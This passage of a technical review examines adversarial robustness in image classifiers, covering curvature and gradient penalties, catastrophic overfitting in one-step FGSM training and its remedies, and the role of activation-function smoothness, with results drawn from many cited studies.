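The loss gradients of these networks were more than ten times as long at test images as at training images, and the gradient penalty did not remove the difference. Normalised curvature differed by at most 15% between the two sets. Srinivas and colleagues do not explain why, but saturation at the training images may be the reason. With two classes, both the loss gradient and H contain the factor 1 − p, and dividing H by the gradient's length cancels it.

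### Does low curvature cause robustness?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that lower curvature is what makes adversarially trained networks robust, and "not a mere by-product" of the training. Their evidence is that CURE, which doesn't train on adversarial examples, produces similar curvature and much of the same robustness. As CURE training progressed, curvature fell and robust accuracy rose.

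CURE also shortens the gradient, so that experiment does not isolate the effect of curvature. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, CURE cut the average gradient length from 19.7 to 8.9, exactly as much as the gradient penalty did, and the networks trained with the two methods were about equally robust. This can happen because, as the formula for H shows, part of the loss's curvature comes from the slope of the score, so a network can lower CURE's curvature penalty by making its score less steep.

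The low-curvature networks come closer to a controlled test, because their normalised curvature fell about fourfold while their gradient became only slightly longer. Their robust accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and softplus with weight decay, which had much the same curvature, gained even less. Low curvature is therefore not enough to make a network robust, which agrees with the bound on the loss. With an average gradient length of 22, a step of 0.1 can raise the loss by 2.2 according to the tangent alone, which would divide the probability of the correct class by nine.

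Lower curvature helps once the gradient is small. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points at distance 0.1 and 4.6 points at distance 0.2, even though the average gradient grew slightly. Curvature should matter more over longer distances, and these are very short compared with the usual test, which changes every value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 and so moves the image a distance of 1.74.

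Low curvature is also more than a by-product of robustness. Adversarial training shortened the average gradient by a factor of 2.5. If the score's gradient shrank by the same factor and the probabilities didn't change, the first part of H would fall by a factor of about 6, and the second part by only 2.5. H actually fell by a factor of 12, so adversarial training probably also reduces the curvature of the scores themselves. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over images.

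Penalising the gradient's direction can also make a network robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained Swin-B so that the gradients of its class scores were large where the image has edges, without penalising their length. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 35.0%, about 60% of the accuracy achieved by adversarial training. A small perturbation barely moves the edges, so this training may also stabilise the gradient's direction, but the experiment did not measure that.

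Lower curvature may be a disadvantage against some attackers. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) finds that a higher learning rate implicitly penalises curvature. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, the largest eigenvalues of the input Hessian grew as the learning rate fell. The networks' gradients also aligned less with those of a separately trained network, and eventually became nearly perpendicular to them. An attacker without access to a network often computes adversarial examples on a substitute, which works less well when the two networks' gradients point in different directions. Mehrpanah and colleagues also use implicit regularisation, but to stabilise gradient-based explanations.

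### Current robust accuracy and its cost

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks published networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 75.3%, achieved by a version of WideResNet-94-16 called MeanSparse. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first, which has the same architecture. The best results above for local linearity regularisation and CURE, 52.8% and 45.5%, are about 22 and 30 points below 75.3%. The penalties account for only part of that gap, since the leading network is also much larger and the attacks differed.

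On ImageNet, the gap is smaller. The highest-ranked networks in February 2025 included adversarially trained versions of Swin-L and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 59.6% for Swin-L at 4/255. Increasing the weight of their gradient penalty brought the smaller Swin-B to 52.5%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 points. Adversarial training of Swin-B gives 56.1%, so about half of the remaining 7-point gap comes from the size of the network. Local linearity regularisation reached 47.0% in 2019, about 13 points below Swin-L.

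Like adversarial training, penalties reduce ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, CURE lowered it by 13.7 points for ResNet-18 and 11.5 for the WideResNet, while adversarial training lowered it by 15.5 and 7.3. For Swin-B, the gradient penalty lowered accuracy by 6.4 points and adversarial training by 7.0. The low-curvature networks lost almost no accuracy, but at such small perturbations adversarial training also reduced it by only half a point.

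Such losses in accuracy are typical of robust networks. Bunzel compares 96 robust networks for CIFAR-10 and 30 for ImageNet with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust networks' ordinary accuracy is on average 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet.

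## Why one-step adversarial training can fail suddenly

One-step adversarial training trains a network on inputs perturbed by FGSM. Each update needs one more gradient than ordinary training, whereas ten-step PGD needs ten more. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports 33 minutes for 100 epochs of FGSM training and 117 minutes for multi-step training. But a network trained with one-step attacks can lose all its robustness to multi-step attacks within a fraction of an epoch. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

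### What one step assumes

FGSM moves to x + ε·sign(∇ℓ(x)), a corner of the box of permitted perturbations. This corner has the highest loss in the box if no entry of the gradient changes sign inside the box, because the loss then rises all the way to the edge in every coordinate. If many entries do change sign, the loss at the corner can be lower than at x.

Early in training, the gradient is usually stable enough. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, study the cosine between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point in the box. For very wide random ReLU networks with one convolutional layer, they prove that this cosine is at least 0.5 for any ε, and close to 1 when ε is small. In their ResNet-18, the cosine started at 0.85.

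### The collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained this ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% higher than under FGSM. Within the next epoch, the test results changed as follows.

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.95 | 0.05 |

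After catastrophic overfitting, a network has almost no robustness on either its training images or new ones, whereas ordinary overfitting leaves it good on training images and worse on new ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes catastrophic overfitting as overfitting to the weaker attack used in training, and reports the same failure with a one-step attack other than FGSM.

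In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) repeated the experiment and saved the weights every 25 batches. The collapse took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% around the same time, so someone watching only clean accuracy would think training was going well.

### How the loss surface bends

A simple example shows how both accuracies can be right. Let t be the fraction of the FGSM step taken, so that t = 0 is the image and t = 1 is the corner. Suppose that early in training the loss along this line is

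ℓ(t) = 0.5 + 1.5t.

The corner has the highest loss, 2.0, and training reduces it. The network can do this by making the loss low throughout the box, or by bending the loss surface so that only the corner is low. The second way might give

ℓ(t) = 0.1 + 8t(1 − t).

The slope at the image is 8, so FGSM still steps in this direction. But it passes over a hill in the loss and lands at 0.1, the same loss as at the image. Halfway along, the loss is 2.1, so the network gives the correct class a probability of only 12% and, with two classes, makes an error. A PGD attack with steps a quarter as long reaches the top of the hill after two steps.

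From then on, the training examples don't show the problem. Each update uses only the corner of the ball, where the loss is already low, so no update reduces the higher loss elsewhere in the ball.

*SORA* provides direct evidence of such hills. A network that had collapsed during training at 8/255 was accurate under FGSM steps of 6/255 but much less accurate under steps of 2/255. The paper calls this dependence on the training step size "epsilon overfitting".

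### A network with four filters

Catastrophic overfitting doesn't require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced it at 10/255 in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, ReLU activations and a linear output. One filter became an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise.

To see why this makes the gradient unstable, consider a network with only that filter, applied to separate patches of the image. Each patch where the filter is active contributes its output weight times the filter to the gradient, and the other patches contribute nothing. If all output weights have the same size, the cosine between the gradients at x and x + η is

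(patches active at both)/√(patches active at x × patches active at x + η).

In the collapsed network, this filter was inactive on most patches of a clean image, but random noise activated it on nearly half. If 2% of patches are active before the noise and 50% after, the cosine is at most √(0.02/0.5) = 0.2.

When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the filter's weights to zero, the cosine for the four-filter network rose from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

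### Random starts

Wong, Rice and Kolter's remedy was to start FGSM from a random point in the box, take a step of size 1.25ε, and clip the result back into the box. They suggested this works because it makes the perturbations more varied.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting ten-step PGD training to the corners of the box. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% without the restriction, so training can succeed without perturbations from the interior. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. For a step of size α in d dimensions, its average squared length is

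d·(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

At α = 1.25ε, the average squared length of the perturbation is 0.79dε², compared with dε² for FGSM. The error of the linear approximation grows roughly in proportion to the squared length, so it is about a fifth smaller than for FGSM.

If step length is what matters, a shorter FGSM step without a random start should work as well as FGSM with one. At ε = 8/255, FGSM training with steps of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for full FGSM steps. All three runs used early stopping, which keeps the weights from before any collapse.

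This also explains why the random start fails for larger perturbations. It shortens the perturbation by about 11% at every ε, while the tangent's error grows with ε. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest ε at which training succeeded from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

### GradAlign

GradAlign keeps the full FGSM step and penalises changes in the gradient's direction. It minimises

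ℓ(x + δ) + λ·[1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))],

where δ is the FGSM perturbation and η is a random point in the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used λ = 0.2 at 8/255 and λ = 2 at 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Like other penalties on the input gradient, it slows training, which took about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

The table shows robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, averaged over five runs without early stopping.

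| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% | 42.1% | 24.0% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.4% | 9.9% | 47.3% | 14.3% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.0% | 33.2% | 52.1% | 38.3% |

At perturbation sizes up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN, all these methods did about equally well. At larger sizes, GradAlign was the only one-step method that never collapsed, but it did much worse than ten-step PGD. GradAlign's 24.0% on SVHN is not far above the 18.5% that a network gets by always predicting the most common digit.

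Two-step training can collapse too. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, its results varied widely between runs, and adding GradAlign raised the average from 9.9% to 29.8%. Two-step training failed even at 8/255 in Qin and colleagues' experiments. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute their better result partly to a learning rate schedule that acts like early stopping.

On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255. FGSM with a random start failed at 6/255, with a robust accuracy of 0.1% compared with 20.6% for plain FGSM. This contradicts the pattern on the smaller images, but it comes from a single run.

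### Does gradient instability cause the collapse?

The failure always involves an unstable gradient, because PGD could never find a higher loss than FGSM if the signs of the gradient's entries stayed the same throughout the box. Two questions need evidence: whether preventing the instability prevents the failure, and what makes the gradient unstable.

The best evidence that gradient change helps cause the collapse comes from adding penalties to FGSM training. With GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse even at 32/255, but some runs at 16/255 collapsed again when they set the penalty weight λ too low. They also tested the CURE penalty on gradient change and a penalty on gradient length. All three penalties worked at 8/255, but at 16/255 penalizing gradient change was more reliable than penalizing gradient length. CURE still prevented the collapse and gave a robust accuracy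 of 25.4%, while the length penalty averaged 13.6% and varied widely between runs.

Such a penalty does not guarantee success. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, ELLE, a local linearity penalty that takes little compute, averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. One near-total collapse and two successes would produce numbers like these.

An explicit penalty isn't necessary either. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) simplified GradAlign by aligning the network's scores instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then removed the alignment and found that adding noise to the images was enough. Gradient instability could still contribute to the failure, since noise may stabilise the gradient indirectly.

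Timing is weaker evidence. In *SORA*, the gradient cosine began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. Pan measured the cosine between the FGSM and PGD attack directions, which fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200–300 batches before the collapse. In both cases instability came before the loss of robustness, but another change in the network could have caused both.

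A 2025 thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, finds that a few "abnormal" adversarial examples, which have a lower loss than the original images, appear before the collapse. Its AAER penalty targets these examples and prevents the collapse. A step that starts uphill can end at a lower loss only if the gradient changes along the way, so this result supports the same mechanism but does not isolate its cause.

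Some studies look for the cause in the data. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, modified image datasets in controlled ways and showed that features that help classification but aren't enough for robust classification can induce the collapse. This is causal evidence that the data can contribute to the collapse, and it suggests why a network might develop an unstable gradient. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) trained networks on separate groups of images and found that, as the step size grew, the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first. Pan found that images with small margins lost their robustness first. These may be largely the same images, because the loss gradient is larger where the network is less confident.

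*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, so the perturbation can contain information about that label. This would explain why accuracy under FGSM sometimes exceeds clean accuracy. The backdoor explanation describes what the network has learned, and is compatible with an unstable gradient being how the collapse happens.

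Pan's own explanation is that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training doesn't push them back. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but destroyed about 70–77% of the robustness. The drift helps explain why the network rarely recovers, but this explanation still depends on gradient instability. The training loss is flat in that direction because it uses the one-step attack, which misses the lost robustness only if the gradient is unstable. Pan also finds that in plain FGSM training the drift has a persistent direction, which a flat loss doesn't explain.

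### Cheaper remedies

Pan and Yao compare over twenty methods using the same network and training schedule. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, plus two later methods tested under AutoAttack on the same benchmark. Times are relative to FGSM training.

| Method | Main change | AutoAttack accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | 37.3% | 1.0 |
| FGSM-RS | random start | 43.1% | 1.0 |
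| N-FGSM | stronger noise, no clipping to the box | 47.8% | 1.0 |
| N-AAER | N-FGSM plus a penalty on abnormal examples | 47.4% | 0.9 |
| GradAlign | penalty on gradient direction | 48.0% | 2.8 |
| lᵖ-FGSM | different step, output penalty | 49.6% | 1.4 |
| LIET | removal of label information | 50.0% | 1.3 |
| NuAT | penalty on output differences | 50.1% | 1.5 |
| Pan's method | output penalties, weight resets | 50.5% | 1.9 |
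| Multi-step PGD | several gradient steps | 50.5% | 3.5 |

These figures aren't comparable with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's. The benchmark averages the weights over training and keeps the checkpoint with the best validation result, so even plain FGSM scores 37.3% after a collapse. Under these conditions, GradAlign is only 20% faster than multi-step training, and several methods that use less compute are more robust.

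*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports the lᵖ-FGSM result and links the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. With an ordinary FGSM step in the same recipe, one of three runs collapsed. This suggests that the lᵖ-FGSM step helps, but three runs are too few to be sure.

*SORA* adapts the step size to the curvature. Let g be the gradient before a step of size α in the direction sign(g), and g′ the gradient after it. The slope along the step changes from ‖g‖₁ to sign(g)·g′. If it changes at a constant rate and is falling, it reaches zero, and the loss its maximum, at

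α* = α/(1 − sign(g)·g′/‖g‖₁).

In the hill example, the slope changes from 8 to −8, so the best step is half as long and ends exactly at the top. SORA estimates this step from earlier batches to avoid computing extra gradients. It replaces α in the numerator with a constant, caps the result at 2ε, and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and α*.

The paper argues that varying the perturbations helps prevent the collapse, but in its experiment on PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, the curvature correction mattered much more. Removing the random draws lowered robust accuracy under PGD only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the adaptive step lowered it to 17.2%. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout, so the correction rarely mattered.

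A method that works on CIFAR-10 may not work on other datasets. At 8/255 on PathMNIST, *SORA* reports AutoAttack accuracies of 35.5% for its own method and 1.9% for both N-FGSM and AAER, with each method's settings fixed in advance. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, NuAT falls to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.6% for LIET. The benchmark results are for 8/255, so they don't show whether these remedies would work at 16/255, where GradAlign reached 20.6% under AutoAttack.

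### What to monitor and when to stop

The training loss, clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM can all look normal during a collapse. Accuracy under a weak multi-step attack can also be misleading. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD broke the network. A gap between accuracy under FGSM and PGD isn't a reliable sign of collapse either, since Pan saw gaps of 15 points in runs that didn't collapse.

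The useful warning that takes the least compute is the cosine similarity from *SORA* between the gradient used to compute the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed image. The warning may last only 50 batches, so one should check the cosine at least every 50 batches. Typical values differ between datasets and no general threshold exists, so one should run a PGD test as soon as the cosine falls sharply below its recent level in that run.

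Accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images should determine when to stop the run. Pan's rule is to act when this accuracy falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value so far. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, it never fell more than 6.5 points below its best value, while in the first bad epoch of every collapse it fell by at least 9.6 points. In one run, a threshold of 10 points delayed the response by one epoch, and the final AutoAttack accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%.

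These thresholds come from 1,000 validation images, where an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. With 200 images the standard error is 3.5 points, so a fall of 8 points could more easily happen by chance. Other datasets and networks need their own thresholds, set just above the largest fall seen in healthy runs.

After stopping, one should go back to weights saved before the cosine began to fall. Pan's method instead resets the weights to their running average and continues training, but this works only if the average is still robust. In plain FGSM training the average eventually drifts too, and without a limit the rule reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs. Once the average has drifted, it is better to change the training method or shorten the step before resuming.

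A network can pass both checks and still fail. One of Pan's networks had a validation accuracy of 43% under PGD but only 7.5% under AutoAttack, and its cosine of 0.055 revealed the failure. Another kept a validation accuracy of 59% and a cosine of 0.85 to the end of training, yet had only 25.6% accuracy on test images under 50-step PGD. Its clean accuracy was 92.6%, compared with about 80% for the robust networks. An unexplained rise of that size is a reason to stop and run AutoAttack on images not used for training or for choosing the checkpoint.

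## Choosing the activation function

The layer-by-layer bound on the gradient change is proportional to max|σ″|, the fastest rate at which the activation's slope changes. So with the same weights, an activation with a smaller max|σ″| should give the network a steadier input gradient. If a steadier gradient makes networks more robust, a smaller max|σ″| should also raise robust accuracy. Training experiments support the first prediction but often contradict the second.

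### What the bound predicts

If the earlier random network with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden neurons uses softplus of sharpness α instead of tanh, max|σ″| is α/4. For α = 1, the bound on the gradient's change is 0.04 per unit of distance. For α = 28, it is 1.1, which is more than the length of the gradient. With the same weights, a proof based on this bound could therefore succeed for α = 1 and fail for α = 28.

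Near an ordinary input, the gradient's change grows more slowly with α than the bound does. A small step in a random direction changes the gradient by about 0.002 per unit of distance for α = 1 and 0.014 for α = 28, so a 28-fold increase in max|σ″| produces only a sixfold increase in the change. The sharper softplus bends over a narrower range, so fewer pre-activations fall within it. About 97% of them lie where the slope is between 0.1 and 0.9 for α = 1, compared with about 6% for α = 28.

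The prediction also holds in some trained networks. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla et al. (2021) adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks with several smooth activations. On a batch of test images, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian was higher for activations with a larger max|σ″|.

They argue that lower curvature should increase the distance to the nearest adversarial example, using the formula that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived for CURE. But the formula assumes that the score and the length of its gradient stay the same, and training with a different activation produces different weights, which changes both. As α falls to zero, softplus approaches a straight line, so with fixed weights the gradient becomes the same at every input, but the network can then compute only linear functions.

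### Smooth adversarial training

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, argue that the abrupt change in ReLU's slope harms both the attack and the weight updates in adversarial training, because both rely on gradients. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one-step attacks of size 4/255 from random starting points, and measured robust accuracy under 200-step PGD.

In the first experiment, the networks always computed their outputs with ReLU, but the backward pass, which computes the gradients, used the slope of softplus with α = 10 instead of ReLU's.

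| Slope used by the attack | Slope used for weight updates | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Softplus | ReLU | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| ReLU | Softplus | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Softplus | Softplus | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Using softplus for the outputs as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7%, 5.7 points above ReLU. Changing only how the network was trained had already gained 3.9 of those points. That network still used ReLU once trained, so its true gradient still jumped.

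More computation did not achieve the same gain with ReLU. A two-step attack during training raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, and training for twice as many epochs lowered it by 1.8 points.

Xie and colleagues then used other smooth activations throughout the network. ELU reached 41.1% and SiLU 42.3%. SmoothReLU reached 40.3% even though it outputs zero for all negative inputs, so the benefit doesn't depend on nonzero outputs there. A ReLU network three times as deep, ResNet-152, reached only 39.4%. Gradient masking probably doesn't explain SiLU's result, since increasing the PGD attack from 50 to 200 steps lowered its accuracy only from 42.7% to 42.3%.

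The ELU experiments tested the effect of a jump in slope more directly. For negative z, ELU equals a(e^z − 1), so its slope is a just below zero and 1 just above. At a = 1 there is no jump. At a = 2 the jump has size 1, as in ReLU, and robust accuracy fell from 41.1% to 33.2%, almost the same as ReLU's. The CELU variant, which uses a(e^(z/a) − 1) and never has a jump, lost at most 0.5 points over the same range of a.

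These results are good evidence that jumps in the activation function's slope hurt one-step adversarial training on ImageNet. They don't show that a smaller max|σ″| is always better. SmoothReLU beat softplus, even though softplus's max|σ″| is 2.5 and SmoothReLU's equals a learned parameter that starts at 400.

Smooth activations also helped less reliably on CIFAR-10. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU beat it by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did worse than ReLU. Their training errors were higher than ReLU's, by 4.1% for SiLU and 10.6% for ELU.

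### Low curvature and overfitting

During long adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while it keeps rising on training images. This is called robust overfitting. It is more gradual than catastrophic overfitting and also occurs with multi-step attacks.

Singla and colleagues studied how the activation function affects it, using ResNet-18, ten-step attacks at 8/255 and 200 epochs of training. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at the end of training for Swish, z·sigmoid(αz), which is SiLU when α = 1.

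| α | Largest σ″ | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Ordinary accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0% | 45.2% | 73.6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 80.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.7% | 49.6% | 83.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0% | 49.9% | 84.5% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.2% | 50.6% | 83.6% |

As α increased, the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images grew from 2 to 39 points, but robust accuracy on the test images also rose. A low max|σ″| reduced overfitting by keeping the network from fitting the training images so closely, and at α = 0.5 the network clearly underfit them.

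A low max|σ″| is most useful when training runs to the end without early stopping. On CIFAR-100, ReLU and SiLU had nearly the same robust accuracy at their best checkpoints (25.9% and 25.8%), which are the ones early stopping would keep. By the end of training, ReLU's accuracy had fallen to 18.8%, while SiLU's had fallen only to 24.3%.

An activation function can have this effect without being smooth. Leaky ReLU has slope k instead of 0 for negative inputs, so its slope jumps by 1 − k at 0. With a jump of 0.5, the gap between training and test images was 4 points, compared with 33 points for ReLU, whose slope jumps by 1. Robust accuracy on test images was again similar, at 48.7% and 49.5%.

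The total change in slope may matter as well as how fast the slope changes. LiSHT, z·tanh(z), has a max|σ″| of only 2, but its slope goes from about −1 to about 1, twice ReLU's total change. It overfitted more than ReLU, with a gap of 45 points.

### A peak between 4 and 10

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied max|σ″| over a much wider range. Their March 2026 preprint uses a family of activations with three forms:

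- The first is softplus with sharpness α, for which max|σ″| is α/4.
- The second is the derivative of the first multiplied by z, which gives Swish. Its max|σ″| is α/2.
- The third is the derivative of the second multiplied by z, and its max|σ″| is α.

They used DAJAT, an adversarial training method with data augmentation, to train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each form and each whole-number α from 1 to 50. The perturbation size was 8/255, and they measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

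The three curves of robust accuracy differed clearly when plotted against α but almost coincided when plotted against max|σ″|, up to a value of about 15. Robust accuracy rose until max|σ″| reached about 4, peaked between 4 and 10, then fell, most steeply for the third form.

Yu and colleagues also tested the second form with TRADES and with DKL, an adversarial training method with a different loss. They repeated the TRADES experiments on the larger WideResNet-28-10 and tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They report a peak in the same range each time.

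The table compares the family at max|σ″| = 7 with common activations, using ResNet-18 and DAJAT on CIFAR-10.

| Activation | Largest absolute value of σ″ | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no finite value | 85.2% | 51.4% |
| Leaky ReLU, k = 0.01 | no finite value | 84.5% | 51.2% |
| ELU | 1 | 78.4% | 43.1% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.9% | 51.7% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 82.6% | 48.8% |
| Swish, α = 1 | 0.5 | 82.5% | 48.1% |
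| First form, α = 28 | 7 | 86.7% | 54.6% |
| Second form, α = 14 | 7 | 87.2% | 54.8% |
| Third form, α = 7 | 7 | 86.1% | 54.5% |

(Yu and colleagues list 0.362 for Mish, which is z·tanh(log(1 + e^z)), but differentiating the formula gives about 0.64.)

They ran each setting only once, so the differences of up to 0.3 points among the three forms mean little, and the limits of 4 and 10 are approximate. The lead of about 3 points over ReLU and GELU is more convincing, because the sweep covered many values of α and showed the same pattern for all three forms. The lead may still be slightly inflated, because they tuned max|σ″| for their own family and had nothing to tune in the other activations.

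Their explanation is that a small max|σ″| leaves the network too close to linear to learn the task well, while a large one makes the loss change sharply when the weights change. Earlier work associates such sharp changes with poorer results on new data. In support, they found that the typical size of the diagonal entries of the parameter Hessian was smallest when max|σ″| was between 4 and 10.

This measurement concerns changes in the weights, so it doesn't show whether the input gradient was stable. It also comes from networks with ordinary training, although it is meant to explain the robustness of adversarially trained networks. The paper's formula for these diagonal entries is incomplete for networks with three or more hidden layers because it omits some of the ways neurons in the same layer affect each other's gradients. The measurements don't depend on that formula.

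### Why max|σ″| is not meaningful alone

Each of the three forms satisfies

σ_α(z) = σ(αz)/α,

where σ is the version with α = 1. Differentiating twice gives σ_α″(z) = α·σ″(αz), so max|σ″| grows in proportion to α. But for a network with one hidden layer and offsets b,

u·σ_α(Wx + b) = (u/α)·σ(αWx + αb).

The right-hand side is a network with the ordinary activation σ and rescaled weights. Both networks compute the same function, so they have the same input gradients, adversarial examples and certified radii. The spectral-norm bound is also the same for both, as it was for the tanh and sigmoid versions of a network.

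In a deeper network, the factors of α between neighbouring hidden layers cancel, so replacing σ_α with σ only requires multiplying the first layer's weights and all offsets by α, and dividing the output weights by α.

Most image classifiers also use batch normalisation. It gives each pre-activation a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. If the activation comes next, changing α has the same effect as multiplying those scales and shifts by α and adjusting the output weights to match.

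The width of the activation's bend therefore matters relative to the spread of the pre-activations. In these families, the slope rises by about 1 in total, so the bend is roughly 1/max|σ″| wide. The learned scales usually start at 1, which gives the pre-activations a spread of 1. At that spread, the range of 4 to 10 for max|σ″| corresponds to a bend between 0.25 and 0.1 wide. If the scales double during training, the same activation acts as if its max|σ″| were twice as large. ReLU has no such width, because max(0, αz)/α = max(0, z) for any α > 0.

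A Swish network with α = 1 could thus compute the same function as the one with α = 14 in the last table, yet training produced robust accuracies of 48.1% and 54.8%. With a low α, the network can still represent all of these functions, so α can only affect which one training finds.

An ordinary Swish network would need its learned scales to start at 14 instead of 1 to train the same way as the α = 14 network. With plain gradient descent, its scales and shifts would also need a learning rate 14² = 196 times as high and a weight decay 196 times as weak. Weight decay penalizes the squares of the weights, and if it also applies to the learned scales, it pulls them towards zero, where a smooth activation is almost linear.

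Rescaling also affects the sharpness measure that Yu and colleagues use. Multiplying a weight by 14 without changing the function divides the corresponding diagonal entry of the parameter Hessian by 196. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have very different sharpness by this measure.

Several experiments fit the view that max|σ″| matters through training. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, found that smooth activations worked well only when weight decay didn't apply to batch normalisation's scales and shifts. The best weight decay also differed between activations. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that robust accuracy differs by up to about 7 points between weight decay values, so the strength of weight decay can matter as much as the activation.

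In *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) learned a single α for the whole network during training. They trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 plus six million generated images. Learning α raised robust accuracy from 49.1% to 60.9% for softplus and from 55.1% to 60.4% for Swish, compared with 59.3% for ReLU. They attribute such gains partly to greater expressive power, but the rescaling argument rules this out for softplus and Swish, so the gain must come from how training uses the extra parameter.

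Changing max|σ″| doesn't always affect training much. CELU with parameter a is a rescaled ELU, with α = 1/a. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, increasing a from 1 to 2 lowered max|σ″| from 1 to 0.5 but changed robust accuracy by only 0.5 points.

The value of max|σ″| is meaningful by itself when the size of the weights is fixed, as in random networks with a given weight distribution or networks whose layers must have spectral norm 1. *RCR-AF* (2025), an earlier paper on the activation family, also assumes limits on the weight matrices when it uses α to control how closely a class of networks can fit random labels.

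### Do the findings conflict?

On CIFAR-10, the three studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. SiLU was less robust than ReLU in all three. In Singla and colleagues' Swish experiments, robust accuracy on test images was highest at max|σ″| = 5, within the range Yu and colleagues recommend. The lowest values of max|σ″| gave the smallest gap between training and test images, but not the highest robust accuracy.

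The two results are compatible if a sharper bend helps the network fit its training data but too sharp a bend makes it overfit. The best α should then be higher when there is more data, which is consistent with Dai and colleagues' results. Learning α helped greatly when they trained with the generated images, but without them it changed the robust accuracy of softplus and Swish networks by between −1.3 and +2.3 points. In their adversarially trained networks, the learned activations moved towards the shape of ReLU.

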